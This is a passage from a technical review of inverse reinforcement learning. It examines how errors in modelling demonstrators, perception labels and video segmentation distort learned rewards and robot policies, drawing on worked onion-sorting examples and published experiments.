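Theorists have mostly studied a related problem, in which the learner sees everything correctly but has the wrong model of how the person chooses. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the wrong model matters more than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looked no more than four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule took this as evidence that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant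 one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can produce a very wrong reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and true action probabilities, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

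Research has found that in any task with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the demonstrator can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. For any dataset and assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

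In one example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). A θ near 0 favours small numbers and a θ near 1 favours large ones. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when θ is below 0.001, they greatly overrate a tiny range of numbers around the one they choose. If they then choose 1, the learner infers a θ near 1 when the true value is near 0. Narrowing the range brings the person's overall behaviour as close to the Boltzmann rule as we like, but the inference stays wrong.

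The proof depends on placing the quirk exactly on the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They therefore also proved a positive result for cases without such quirks. It requires a single best-fitting reward, and it requires the log of each action's probability to curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. This second condition is called strong log-concavity. The average reward error then satisfies

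E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence],

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and the divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

The condition implies that an action which becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a 3 × 3 grid that violates this condition, where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

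Their experiments support the positive result. In three grid mazes, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about near-term rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The researchers also built a model of human play from recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In every test, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward, and small errors in the model never led to a disastrously wrong reward.

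But the guarantee can be very loose. For a person with wrong beliefs about what their actions do, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the error in those beliefs multiplied by 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With the onion task's five actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that multiplier is 100,000.

### What carries over to perception errors

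These results apply fairly directly to wrong action labels if one treats the worker and the camera as a single demonstrator. The log-concavity condition must then hold for the two together, and label errors can break it. If the recogniser confuses the two placements 30% of the time, the record will show at least 30% binning, even for a worker who never bins anything. All rewards that make binning very unattractive then predict almost the same record, so the log-probability flattens where the theorem requires it to keep curving downwards.

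The bound applies less well to wrong state labels, because it averages over states the expert actually visits, while a misread frame is recorded as a visit to some other state. The harm depends on how common each state is, which the bound does not account for.

The onion reversal also differs from the negative theorem, which concerns tiny mismatches. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.3, a learner that expects a nearly perfect sorter would predict that the worker bins about 99% of "blemished" onions, but the recorded figure is 21%, so the large effect comes with a large mismatch. The theorem's effect appears only when the person has a particular reward, whereas a camera's mistakes depend on things like light and angle, not on what the worker wants.

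The experiments by Hong and colleagues apply least of all to perception errors. They biased only the demonstrator and gave the learner the correct states and actions, so their reassuring results are not evidence about detector errors.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is more relevant to this question because it covers learners with wrong beliefs about the state, but they infer rewards from people's preferences between behaviours instead of from demonstrations. Its bound on the bias caused by wrong beliefs scales with the square root of the average belief error, so halving the bound requires cutting that error to a quarter.

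### Wrong rewards that work, and nearly right ones that fail

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue against Hong and colleagues that a bound on the distance between two reward functions is little help in predicting how a robot will behave. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates an enormous distance but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs creates almost no distance but reverses the ranking.

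Skalse and Abate instead ask whether two rewards rank policies in the same order. This happens exactly when some combination of three changes turns one reward into the other:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action, as long as the expected reward stays the same
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state.

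The last change is known as potential shaping. A learner might wrongly infer that the worker gets a bonus for lifting an onion to their face, but if the inferred reward subtracts that bonus when the worker moves the onion away, the best policy stays the same.

Perception errors that cause only these changes are harmless. When half the onions are blemished, random label flips weaken both of the worker's preferences equally, as if the worker had a lower β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β only rescales the reward. Rescaling is no longer harmless when it affects only part of the reward. For example, if the reward also includes the effort of reaching the bin, and the camera measures that effort correctly, the weakened dislike of blemishes may no longer outweigh the effort.

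A robot needs only the best policy, not a full ranking of policies, so even some larger errors are harmless. A 2-centimetre shift in perceived position doesn't matter if the goal is a wide bin. It also cancels out if the robot watches its own gripper through the same camera, because it misjudges the gripper's position by the same amount. A robot that locates its gripper with joint sensors would be off by 2 centimetres, which could make it miss a narrow slot.

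Even a reversed preference can produce sensible behaviour. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.3, the learned policy returns every onion to the belt. This is reasonable for a robot with the same detector, since 79% of the onions that the detector marks as blemished are good, unless letting a blemished onion through is more than about four times as bad as wasting a good one. But if the robot later gets a perfect detector, it will still return every blemished onion, because the learned reward favours doing so.

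Arora and Doshi note that two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different policies. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for binning a blemished onion and then ends. The learner infers this reward correctly, but mislabelled frames lead it to add a reward of 0.02 for each time step spent inspecting. With γ = 0.99, inspecting forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, which is more than the 1 for binning, so the robot keeps inspecting the onion and never bins it.

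Skalse and Abate also prove, more generally, that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee an approximately correct ranking of policies if the observed policy is even slightly off. For example, a worker who bins blemished onions 50.1% of the time and one who bins them 49.9% of the time have weak but opposite preferences, and a tiny error can make one look like the other. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible rewards, so it does not mean that small errors usually have this effect. A conscientious sorter has a strong preference, and in the onion example only an error rate above p reverses the inferred preference.

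Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that, in the worst case, any error in the transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee. Perception mistakes can also cause this kind of error if the learner estimates the transitions from the same footage. When an onion's label flickers from "bad" to "good" while the worker holds it, the learner may infer that blemishes sometimes heal during inspection.

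## How do errors in dividing a video into steps reach a multi-step policy?

Whether a robot should drop an onion into the bin depends on what it has already done. It should let go if it has inspected the onion and found a blemish, but turn back if it has not inspected it yet, even though a camera image could be identical in both cases. The "unknown" label in Suresh and Doshi's model records a little of this history in the state. Designing such labels by hand takes a lot of work for longer tasks, so many methods divide the demonstration into subtasks, learn a reward for each one and keep a record of which are complete.

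*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) uses a small grid world to illustrate why an agent needs a record of the goals it has reached. A simulated agent must reach two goals in order, with a narrow passage between them. In the passage, the best move depends on whether the agent has already reached the first goal. An agent that knew only its position never learned the right behaviour there.

Dividing a task also gives the robot earlier feedback. If the only reward comes at the end, a robot learning by trial and error has to complete the whole task by luck before it learns anything. For example, a car that pulls up in the wrong place to parallel park gets no feedback until it fails to reverse into the gap.

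### Early ways of finding the steps

Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, learned rewards from about a dozen phone videos each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a liquid. They ran every frame through a network already trained to classify photographs and used about 1.5 million of its internal activations as features. To cut a video in two, their program tries every possible cut and keeps the one that leaves the frames within each part most alike, measured by the average standard deviation of the features. For more steps, it searches the rest of the video recursively. The researcher chooses the number of steps in advance.

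A classifier then learns to score how much a frame looks like each step. The total reward for a frame is

R = 2R₂ + 4R₃ + 8R₄ + …,

where R₂ is the score for the second step, R₃ for the third, and so on. The first step earns nothing because the robot starts there. Each step counts for twice as much as the one before, which gives the robot a reason to move on.

HIRL finds steps from the motion instead of the image. Over a short stretch, it approximates the next state as a fixed matrix times the current state, plus noise. A change in the matrix marks a transition, such as when a car stops pulling up and starts to reverse. HIRL groups transitions that happen at similar places and times across demonstrations, and each group becomes a subgoal region. It then adds a list to the state with one entry per subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the agent enters that region, but only if the previous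 entry is already 1. Ordinary IRL on this enlarged state gives a reward that depends on which subgoals the agent has reached.

SWIRL, a closely related algorithm, learns a separate reward for each stretch between transitions and discards any group of transitions that doesn't appear in every demonstration. Sermanet and colleagues note that SWIRL works with low-dimensional states, while their method starts from pixels. Before HIRL or SWIRL could be used on video, a perception pipeline would have to supply positions and angles, and a jump in an estimated position could look like a change in the motion.

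### What the early experiments tested

Sermanet and colleagues used intersection over union to compare the steps their program found with steps people had marked. They also tested the learned rewards on new videos, counting a step as present when its score exceeded 0.5. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Steps found in training videos | Random cuts, in order | Learned rewards on new videos | Random guessing |
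|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, 2 steps | 76.1 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 33.6 |
| Door, 3 steps | 66.9 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| Pouring, 2 steps | 91.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 31.1 |
| Pouring, 3 steps | 58.8 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 25.1 |

Random cuts scored well because the steps had fairly similar lengths. When the pouring videos were divided into three steps, the program's cuts were only slightly better than random ones. When they were divided into two, the cut usually fell when the glass was about half full, which is a visible change but hardly a separate step. In one video, the pouring reward stayed flat while liquid ran into the glass, perhaps because the liquid and the glass were both transparent.

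Even with these rewards, a real robot learned to open a door. It started with a motion that worked about 10% of the time and opened the door consistently after 11 rounds of 10 attempts. It learned about as fast as a robot whose reward came from a motion sensor on the handle. A two-step reward with an overlap of around 75% can therefore be good enough when the task has one large visual change and the robot already succeeds occasionally. Sermanet and colleagues did not deliberately worsen the segmentation to see when learning failed, and they say the minimum accuracy is unclear.

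Krishnan and colleagues tested HIRL's robustness on simulated parallel parking with five demonstrations. Each time step had a 10% chance of a random 5-degree change in steering. After 1,250 practice episodes, the car parked successfully 93% of the time with HIRL, compared with 60% for a baseline without steps. When they hid the car's speed, HIRL reached 86% after 2,000 episodes and the baseline stayed below 10%. The progress list helped because it indicated whether the car was pulling up or reversing, which could not be determined from position alone. Changing the car's starting position did little harm, nor did moderate random shifts in the positions of the parked cars.

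These tests cover noisy steering, altered surroundings and a missing variable. All of them gave the learner demonstrations as exact simulator states, and none moved a step boundary or deleted a step, so the results are not evidence of robustness to vision errors.

### What each timing error does to the reward

Suppose a worker inspects an onion for 90 frames, carries it to the bin for 5 and releases it over the next 5. If the program marks the end of inspection 5 frames late, all the carrying frames become part of the inspection step. A robot can then earn the inspection reward by carrying an onion towards the bin, even if it has not inspected the onion. The error adds only 5 frames to the 90-frame inspection step but removes half of the 10-frame placement step.

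If a boundary is placed too early, some frames in which the worker is still examining the onion count as placement. This can do more harm when later steps have larger rewards, as they do in the formula of Sermanet and colleagues. If the classifier learns to associate an onion in front of the face with placement, the robot can get part of the larger reward without going near the bin.

HIRL uses the boundaries between steps to locate subgoals, so a timing error in a boundary becomes a position error in the subgoal. At 30 frames per second, a hand moving at 60 centimetres per second covers 10 centimetres in 5 frames. If every boundary is 5 frames late, the subgoal is 10 centimetres too far along the path. If the timing error is random, with a standard deviation of 5 frames, the average position stays about right but the region around it grows. A region that covers 95% of the recorded transitions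 would extend about 20 centimetres in each direction, even if the worker changed steps at the same point every time. The robot could then get credit for a subgoal while still 20 centimetres short of it.

A missed step removes a subgoal, and the harm depends on whether the robot can physically reach the later subgoals without that step. A robot cannot place an onion that it has not picked up, so losing the "pick up" subgoal mostly slows learning. But it can place an onion without inspecting it, so if the segmentation misses that step, the quickest way to collect the remaining rewards is to skip the inspection.

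SWIRL discards transitions that don't appear in every demonstration, which makes it more likely to lose a real subgoal. Suppose the program detects the start of inspection in 95% of demonstrations, independently each time. With 12 demonstrations, the chance of finding it in all of them is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%, leaving a 46% chance that the subgoal disappears. The rule also removes almost all false transitions that occur at random, but it keeps those that appear in every demonstration, for example because the worker always passes behind the same post.

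An extra cut creates a false subgoal. If it lies on the route that the robot would take anyway, the main cost is a larger state to learn about. Krishnan and colleagues built two examples of this cost:

- In a maze with only one route to the exit, the subgoals added no information. HIRL accumulated 60% less reward during learning than IRL without steps, although the best policies were about equally good.
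- In a pinball game, HIRL treated every bounce as a new step. It accumulated about 24% less reward during learning than IRL without steps, but its best policy earned 0.72 compared with 0.42.

A false subgoal becomes more serious when the surroundings change. Suppose the worker always paused beside a trolley, and the program mistook the pause for a step. HIRL's progress list does not count any later subgoal until the robot has visited that spot. If someone parks the trolley there, the robot cannot reach the spot, so HIRL never records the task as complete, even if the robot sorts the onion perfectly.

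If the segmentation puts steps in the wrong order, the policy can learn a false prerequisite. Suppose it puts placement before inspection. The progress list then does not count an inspection that happens before placement. A robot that picks up, inspects and places an onion correctly gets credit only for picking up and placing, and must retrieve the onion and inspect it again to finish. Under the formula of Sermanet and colleagues, the same mistake gives inspection a weight of 4 and placement a weight of 2, so the robot earns the most reward by holding the onion in front of the camera and never putting it down.

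### Recognising the step while the robot acts

A robot cannot determine its current step from a demonstration alone, even a perfectly segmented one. Sermanet and colleagues' program needs the whole video to find the cuts, but a robot in the middle of a task has only the frames so far. They avoid having to identify the current step by adding up the scores for all the steps in every frame, without tracking progress. HIRL instead checks whether the robot has entered the next subgoal region. Newer methods such as REDS and SARM use a model to estimate the current subtask from images.

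If the system misidentifies the current step during training, it applies the wrong reward. If it marks inspection as finished too early, it rewards the robot for placing an onion that the robot has not examined. If it misses the end of inspection, it keeps rewarding the robot for looking. The same mistakes also affect the robot's behavior after training, because the policy uses the estimated step to choose actions.

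A method that scores each frame separately recovers from a mistake as soon as it reads the next frame correctly, while a method that keeps a record of progress can stay wrong until the end of the task. But scoring frames separately makes it impossible to distinguish moments that look the same, which can also cause errors. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) asked a vision-language model to estimate progress on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from frames in shuffled order. The correlation between estimated progress and the true order of the frames was 0.54. When *RM-VLM* used the model's own labels to split each episode at the end of the first subgoal, and estimated progress within each part, the correlation rose to 0.99.

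### How small labelling errors add up

Parac and Ardon track progress with a reward machine, a small state machine that records which steps are done and gives reward accordingly. For the onion task, its states could be "nothing done", "picked up", "inspected" and "placed". Labels such as "onion in hand" move it from one state to the next. The experiments below concern such labels in reinforcement learning. Experts wrote the reward machines, and no reward was inferred from videos of people, so the results apply to recognising steps during the task, not to segmenting a demonstration.

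In one experiment, an agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid containing a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Five yes-or-no labels record whether it is on something red, green, blue, circular or triangular. In the Logic task it must visit all six objects, red first, then blue, then green. In the Safety task it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid all triangles.

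Parac and Ardon started with correct labels and flipped each one independently with a fixed probability, both in the training data and during the final test. Under "naive" tracking, which treats every label as correct, flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of labels made the tracked task state wrong in 15%, 46% and 75% of Logic episodes. The figures were 11%, 37% and 64% on Safety, where a single false report of a triangle can make the machine record a failure.

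A simple formula gives similar numbers. If an episode has n chances for a label to corrupt the record, and each goes wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With n = 30, the formula gives 14%, 45% and 79%, close to the Logic results. With n = 23, it gives 11%, 37% and 69%, close to the Safety results. Both values of n were fitted to the results, not counted from the steps. The training episodes averaged about 47 steps with five labels per step, or roughly 235 labels, so n = 30 would mean that only about one label in eight could do lasting damage. The formula's figures are too high at the 5% rate in both tasks, possibly because episodes vary in length, which makes the average chance of an error lower than if every episode had the average length.

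Under this formula, keeping the record intact in 95% of episodes with n = 30 requires a label error rate of at most about 0.17%. Longer tasks need more accurate labels, since doubling n roughly halves this limit.

### Keeping a probability for each step

A tracker can avoid committing itself to every label by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each state of the reward machine. After each new label L̃, the belief tracker of Parac and Ardon updates the probability of each state u′ according to

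new belief in u′ ∝ Σ_u (old belief in u) × C(u, u′, L̃),

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ_L P(L | u) × 1[L moves the machine from u to u′] × P(L̃ | L).

Here L̃ is the set of labels that the vision system reports, and L is a possible set of true labels. P(L̃ | L) is the observation model, which contains the detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms. P(L | u) is the probability of L at this point in the task.

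An example shows what the second of these adds. The task is to reach a red object, and the detector reports "red" but no shape. Every object in the grid has both a shape and a colour, so the report must contain a mistake. Naive tracking would still mark the task as complete. If the detector finds 90% of true features and raises false alarms 5% of the time, the belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object remains at 94%. If the detector reports "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the task is complete rises to 84%.

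The next table gives average success rates (%) over five training runs. "Simple belief" is an earlier method, independent belief updating, which keeps probabilities but doesn't use knowledge of which labels are plausible at each point. "Full belief" uses the equations above.

| Task | Labels flipped | Naive | Simple belief | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0% | 98 | 91 | 99 |
| Logic | 0.5% | 84 | 74 | 91 |
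| Logic | 2% | 55 | 0 | 79 |
| Logic | 5% | 16 | 0 | 52 |
| Safety | 0% | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 82 | 80 | 90 |
| Safety | 2% | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Safety | 5% | 42 | 59 | 79 |

Naive tracking fails roughly as often as it loses track of the task. On Safety at the 5% rate, its record was wrong in 64% of episodes but the agent still succeeded in 42%, so some episodes succeeded despite a wrong record. Full belief tracking recovers much of the loss, but the simple version, which also uses probabilities, never succeeded on Logic once 2% of labels were wrong. Parac and Ardon attribute this to its flat assumptions about the true labels, which spread the belief over too many states.

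The full tracker needs the detector's error rates, and in these tests it had the correct ones. Parac and Ardon therefore repeated the Logic test with incorrect rates. With 2% of labels flipped, success stayed at 79% when the assumed rate was half the true rate and fell only to 77% when it was double. With 5% flipped, halving the rate gave 54% success, about the same as using the correct rate, but doubling it reduced success to zero because the tracker gave the labels so little weight that its belief became too vague to learn from. Underestimating the error rate was safer than overestimating it here, but the researchers tested only two wrong assumptions on one task.

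### When the errors are not independent

Random flips are a favourable case for belief tracking, because its equations assume that mistakes in different frames are independent. But if glare makes a closed drawer look open for 50 frames, the tracker counts 50 pieces of evidence instead of one.

Parac and Ardon also tested real vision errors in a simulated scene where a robot arm operates a drawer, a window and their locks. Gemma 4, a vision-language model, labelled every tenth frame, and a program filled in labels for the frames in between, so one wrong answer could affect several frames. The model was at least 97% accurate on whether the drawer and window were unlocked, but 75% accurate on whether the drawer was open and only 59% accurate on whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been 64% accurate.

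The effect of these errors depended on the task. When the robot had to open both the drawer and the window, it succeeded 59% of the time with naive tracking and 98% with full belief tracking, matching the result with perfect labels. When it had to close and lock both, it succeeded 16% of the time with naive tracking, 53% with full belief tracking and 97% with perfect labels. This was the only task that required the system to recognise that the drawer and window were closed. The belief tracker also used reward machines with extra states for intermediate conditions such as "unlocked", so its advantage over naive tracking may not come from belief tracking alone.

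The learning algorithm also mattered. A different method for training the policy raised success on the closing task from 53% to 92%, although the reward still came from the same faulty labels. That method did worse on two tasks that involved moving a cube, so it does not help on every task. But the gain on the closing task means that a low success rate cannot be blamed on perception alone.

### Learning the steps from noisy labels

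A correct reward machine is a large advantage, because the tracker knows which steps exist and in what order they come. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, removed it by having a program learn the machine itself from noisy labels. The program, called Prob-IRM, looks for a set of logical rules with the lowest score, where

score = length of the rules + penalties for the recorded histories that the rules fail to explain.

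The program gives more weight to histories with more certain labels. The agent trains with the current machine, and the program learns a new one when the agent produces a history that is probably inconsistent with the current machine.

Such a score offers some protection against random segmentation errors. If one recording in twelve contains a false step, the penalty for leaving that step unexplained may be smaller than the penalty for adding a rule to explain it. If all twelve contain the same false step, their combined penalty outweighs that of the extra rule, so systematic errors would still end up in the machine.

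Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods that used hand-designed reward machines across several levels of label noise. It also outperformed a neural network that had to learn its own memory of past events.

This is again reinforcement learning, and the agent has information that a video of a worker would not supply. It makes its own attempts and receives a signal from the environment showing whether each one reached the goal or failed. Failed attempts help the program identify which steps are necessary. A competent worker never places an onion without inspecting it first, so the footage doesn't show what happens when someone skips that step.

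## Can a reward learned from imperfectly segmented video still train a good policy?

The most direct early test used a simulated robot arm with two joints, which had to reach for an orange target and a green one. Goo and Niekum (2018), in *One-Shot Learning of Multi-Step Tasks from Observation via Activity Localization*, used an error-prone program to divide videos of the task into steps, learned a reward for each step, and trained the arm on those rewards. They repeated the training with perfectly divided videos. The arm usually succeeded in both cases, but the results are too uneven to show how much the program's errors hurt performance.

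### From one segmented video to a reward

The method starts with one demonstration that a person has divided into steps. One video is too little to learn a reward from, so the method looks for more examples of the same steps in unsegmented videos. It cuts these videos into short snippets and uses a classifier to label each snippet with a step.

An ordinary classifier would need many labelled examples of each step. Goo and Niekum instead used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. For the arm they used a method called MAML, which looks for starting weights θ that need only a small correction:

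θ′ = θ − α∇L_demo(θ).

Here L_demo is the classification error on the segmented demonstration, and α sets the size of the correction. During meta-training, the program adjusts θ until the corrected weights θ′ also work well on other videos of the same task.

A second network then learns the order of frames within each step. It takes two frames x and y and outputs a number g(x, y), which is positive if y looks like the later one. The usual loss for an output of this kind is

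L = −log σ(g(x, y)) if y really is later, and −log(1 − σ(g(x, y))) if x is,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the number into a probability. This frame-order loss needs no further labels, because the video itself shows which frame came first. The trained network supplies a progress reward. The arm gains reward as the scene comes to look like a later part of the step and loses reward as it comes to look like an earlier part.

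Since only the order counts, it doesn't matter if one worker inspects an onion for 30 frames and another for 90. Some methods instead label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed. According to *SARM* (2025), a fully flattened shirt can then receive a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

### How accurate the labels were

Goo and Niekum used mean intersection over union to measure the classifier's overlap with the true steps. They also tested the classifier on ActivityNet, a collection of real videos of human activities, using a meta-learning method called Reptile.

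| Test videos | Ordinary classifier | Meta-learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, two steps, tasks used in training | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Arm, two steps, new tasks | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Arm, three steps, new tasks | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Arm with a third joint | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| ActivityNet, held-out activities | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Suppose each predicted stretch is as long as the true one. With an overlap score of I, a share (1 − I)/(1 + I) of the predicted frames then comes from outside the step. The frame-order network learns from pairs of frames, and the next table shows how many pairs these stray frames would affect if the program picked pairs at random.

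| Overlap score | Stray frames | Pairs with no stray frame | Pairs with one | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8% | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.69 | 18% | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.29 | 55% | 20% | 49% | 31% |

For the policy experiment, Goo and Niekum generated 799 new videos of the orange-and-green task and labelled them with the meta-learned classifier. The labelling errors were probably close to those in the first two rows. Goo and Niekum suggest that their approach may also work with noisy labels on real video, but they did not train a policy on labels as poor as those in the last row.

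### What the arm achieved

Each policy had 300 trials per target. A trial succeeded if the arm reached the target and stayed there for more than 32 frames.

| Source of the reward | Orange target | Green target |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 288 (96%) | 295 (98%) |
| 799 videos, noisy segmentation | 256 (85%) | 204 (68%) |
| 799 videos, perfect segmentation | 236 (79%) | 249 (83%) |
| Single segmented demonstration | 12 (4%) | 21 (7%) |
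| 799 videos, no segmentation | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Many videos with imperfect labels were far more useful than one video with perfect labels, and the same videos without labels were useless. These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance.

Goo and Niekum also conclude that noisy segmentation eventually produced as good a policy as perfect segmentation. Their learning curves cover only the orange target, where noisy labels did better by 7 percentage points. Noisy labels did worse on the green target, by 15 points. If the policies being compared were equally good, chance in the trials would produce a gap as large as the orange one about once in 30 experiments (z ≈ 2.1), and one as large as the green one about once in 50,000 (z ≈ 4.3).

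Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of both gaps than label errors alone. The classifier may have made more mistakes on the green step, but that would not explain why noisy labels beat perfect ones on the orange step. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights and explores randomly, so the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a mediocre one in the next. Running 300 trials measures one policy precisely but does not measure this variation, and Goo and Niekum do not state how many policies they trained for each entry in the table.

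Noisy labels led to scores 4 points lower than perfect labels did, averaged over the two targets. But the gap differed by 22 points between the targets, so the errors might not lower scores at all, or might lower them by well over 10 points.

Even with perfect segmentation, the learned reward fell 17 points short of the true reward on orange and 15 points short on green. The frame-order reward therefore probably hurt performance more than the labelling errors did.

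The table also gives success rates for the two reaches separately, although the task requires both. If the two reaches succeeded independently, the arm would complete the whole task 58% of the time with noisy labels, 65% with perfect labels and 94% with the true reward. A real sequence could be harder, because the second reach must start wherever the first one ended.

### Why the errors may have done little harm

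The arm could reach for the targets in either order, which may have protected the reward from labelling errors. Goo and Niekum did not test this explanation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 videos, half show orange first and half show green first. In the green-first videos, the orange step begins where the green step ended, so 50 correct orange clips start with the arm at the green target. If the classifier ends the orange step too late in 40% of the orange-first videos, another 20 orange clips run on until the arm is near green. The arm is then near green early in 50 orange clips and late in 20. The network learns that being near green usually comes before being near orange, which is correct for a reward meant to draw the arm towards orange.

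If all 100 videos show orange first, no correct orange clip contains the arm at the green target. The same error rate produces 40 clips that end near green and none that start there, so the network learns to treat moving on to green as further progress on the orange step. This could happen even at an error rate of 5%, because no correct clip would offset the five wrong ones.

The published reward curves fit this explanation. In a video where the arm reached orange and then green, the accumulated orange reward rose during the first movement and fell during the second, whether the labels were noisy or perfect. If stray green frames had distorted the learned order, the orange reward would probably have kept rising.

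The varying order of the targets may also explain why training without segmentation failed completely. In whole videos, the arm is near orange before green about as often as after it, so the order of the frames does not point towards either target. Goo and Niekum attribute the failure more generally to whole videos mixing relevant and irrelevant frames. If every video had shown orange first, the unsegmented version would have had a consistent direction to learn. Their task may therefore have made segmentation look more necessary than it often is, and segmentation errors look less harmful than they often are.

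### When the steps always come in the same order

Onion sorting has a fixed order, so when an "inspect" clip ends late, the extra frames always show the onion on its way to the bin or the belt. Even random timing errors therefore distort the reward in one direction, because late endings add frames that count as extra progress and early endings add nothing to cancel them. Frames from the previous step do less harm because they come at the start of the clip, where a low score is correct.

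On the other hand, a fixed order can make segmentation unnecessary. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, applied the frame-order idea to whole videos. Their network gives each frame a score u, and the probability that frame i comes after frame j is

exp u(i) / (exp u(i) + exp u(j)).

They assume that demonstrations progress steadily towards the goal, and they warn that the score is unsafe as a reward by itself. The network learns only from expert frames, so it may overrate unfamiliar ones, and the policy will learn to reach them. They therefore multiply the progress reward by (D/(1 − D))^α, where D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a frame came from an expert video and α sets how strongly this counts. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from the time between frames, describes the same risk for any reward model trained only on successful demonstrations. This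 weakness may account for some of the 15 to 17 points that Goo and Niekum's arm lost with perfect segmentation.

Progress can also look right when an essential step is missing. A robot storing an object in a drawer must open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If it closes an empty drawer, the final image still looks like success. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether progress rewards detect such mistakes by pairing each of 180 correct demonstrations with a copy that had some segments in the wrong order. ReWiND, an earlier method that learns progress partly from videos played backwards, gave the correct version a higher average reward in only 55% of the pairs, barely better than guessing.

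RoboLongR, the paper's own method, got 90% right. It trains on demonstrations in which two neighbouring segments are swapped, with the target reward set to zero from the first misplaced frame onwards. The network also retains information from earlier frames, so its score can depend on whether the object ever went into the drawer.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies on 18 simulated tasks, using three random seeds and 50 trials per seed. The table shows average success rates.

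| Tasks | ReWiND | RoboLongR | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks where order matters strongly | 23.6% | 37.8% | 14.2 |
| 9 tasks with a flexible order | 21.6% | 25.9% | 4.2 |
| All 18 | 22.6% | 31.8% | 9.2 |

The larger gain on the first group is consistent with sensitivity to order helping, although the two groups also require different kinds of movement. Removing only the reordered videos from training lowered average success from 31.8% to 24.3%. On four tasks with a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10.

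The spread between seeds was roughly 2 to 4 points on the order-dependent tasks. Chance alone would usually produce a spread of about 7 points over 50 independent trials at a 50% success rate, so the observed spread may understate the uncertainty.

Training on reordered videos can mark valid sequences as wrong when several orders are acceptable. Someone setting a table can put down the fork or the plate first, but the training would still treat a video with those steps swapped as wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method can penalise a robot for recovering from a mistake. A method for onion sorting could safely treat "place, then inspect" as an error, but the same rule would have been wrong for Goo and Niekum's arm.

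### Later evidence on imperfect labels

No one appears to have published a repeat of Goo and Niekum's comparison with several training runs per condition. The nearest substitute is *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which came from the same laboratory a year later. It ranked whole attempts at a task from worst to best and learned a reward that gives higher totals to better attempts. The loss has the same form as Yang and colleagues' formula, with an attempt's total reward in place of a frame's score.

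Brown and colleagues added noise by randomly swapping neighbouring attempts in the ranking. They used Hopper, a simulated robot that has to move forward without falling, and averaged nine runs at each noise level. Performance held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Because each swap exchanged neighbours, most wrong pairs probably involved attempts of similar quality, which are the least damaging to confuse.

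They also collected rankings from online workers for eight Atari games. After a majority vote, the workers' judgements agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The trained program still outperformed the best demonstration in five of the eight games. These experiments suggest that a reward learned from comparisons can tolerate many scattered mistakes. They do not cover a fixed order of steps, where the mistakes all favour the same wrong behaviour.

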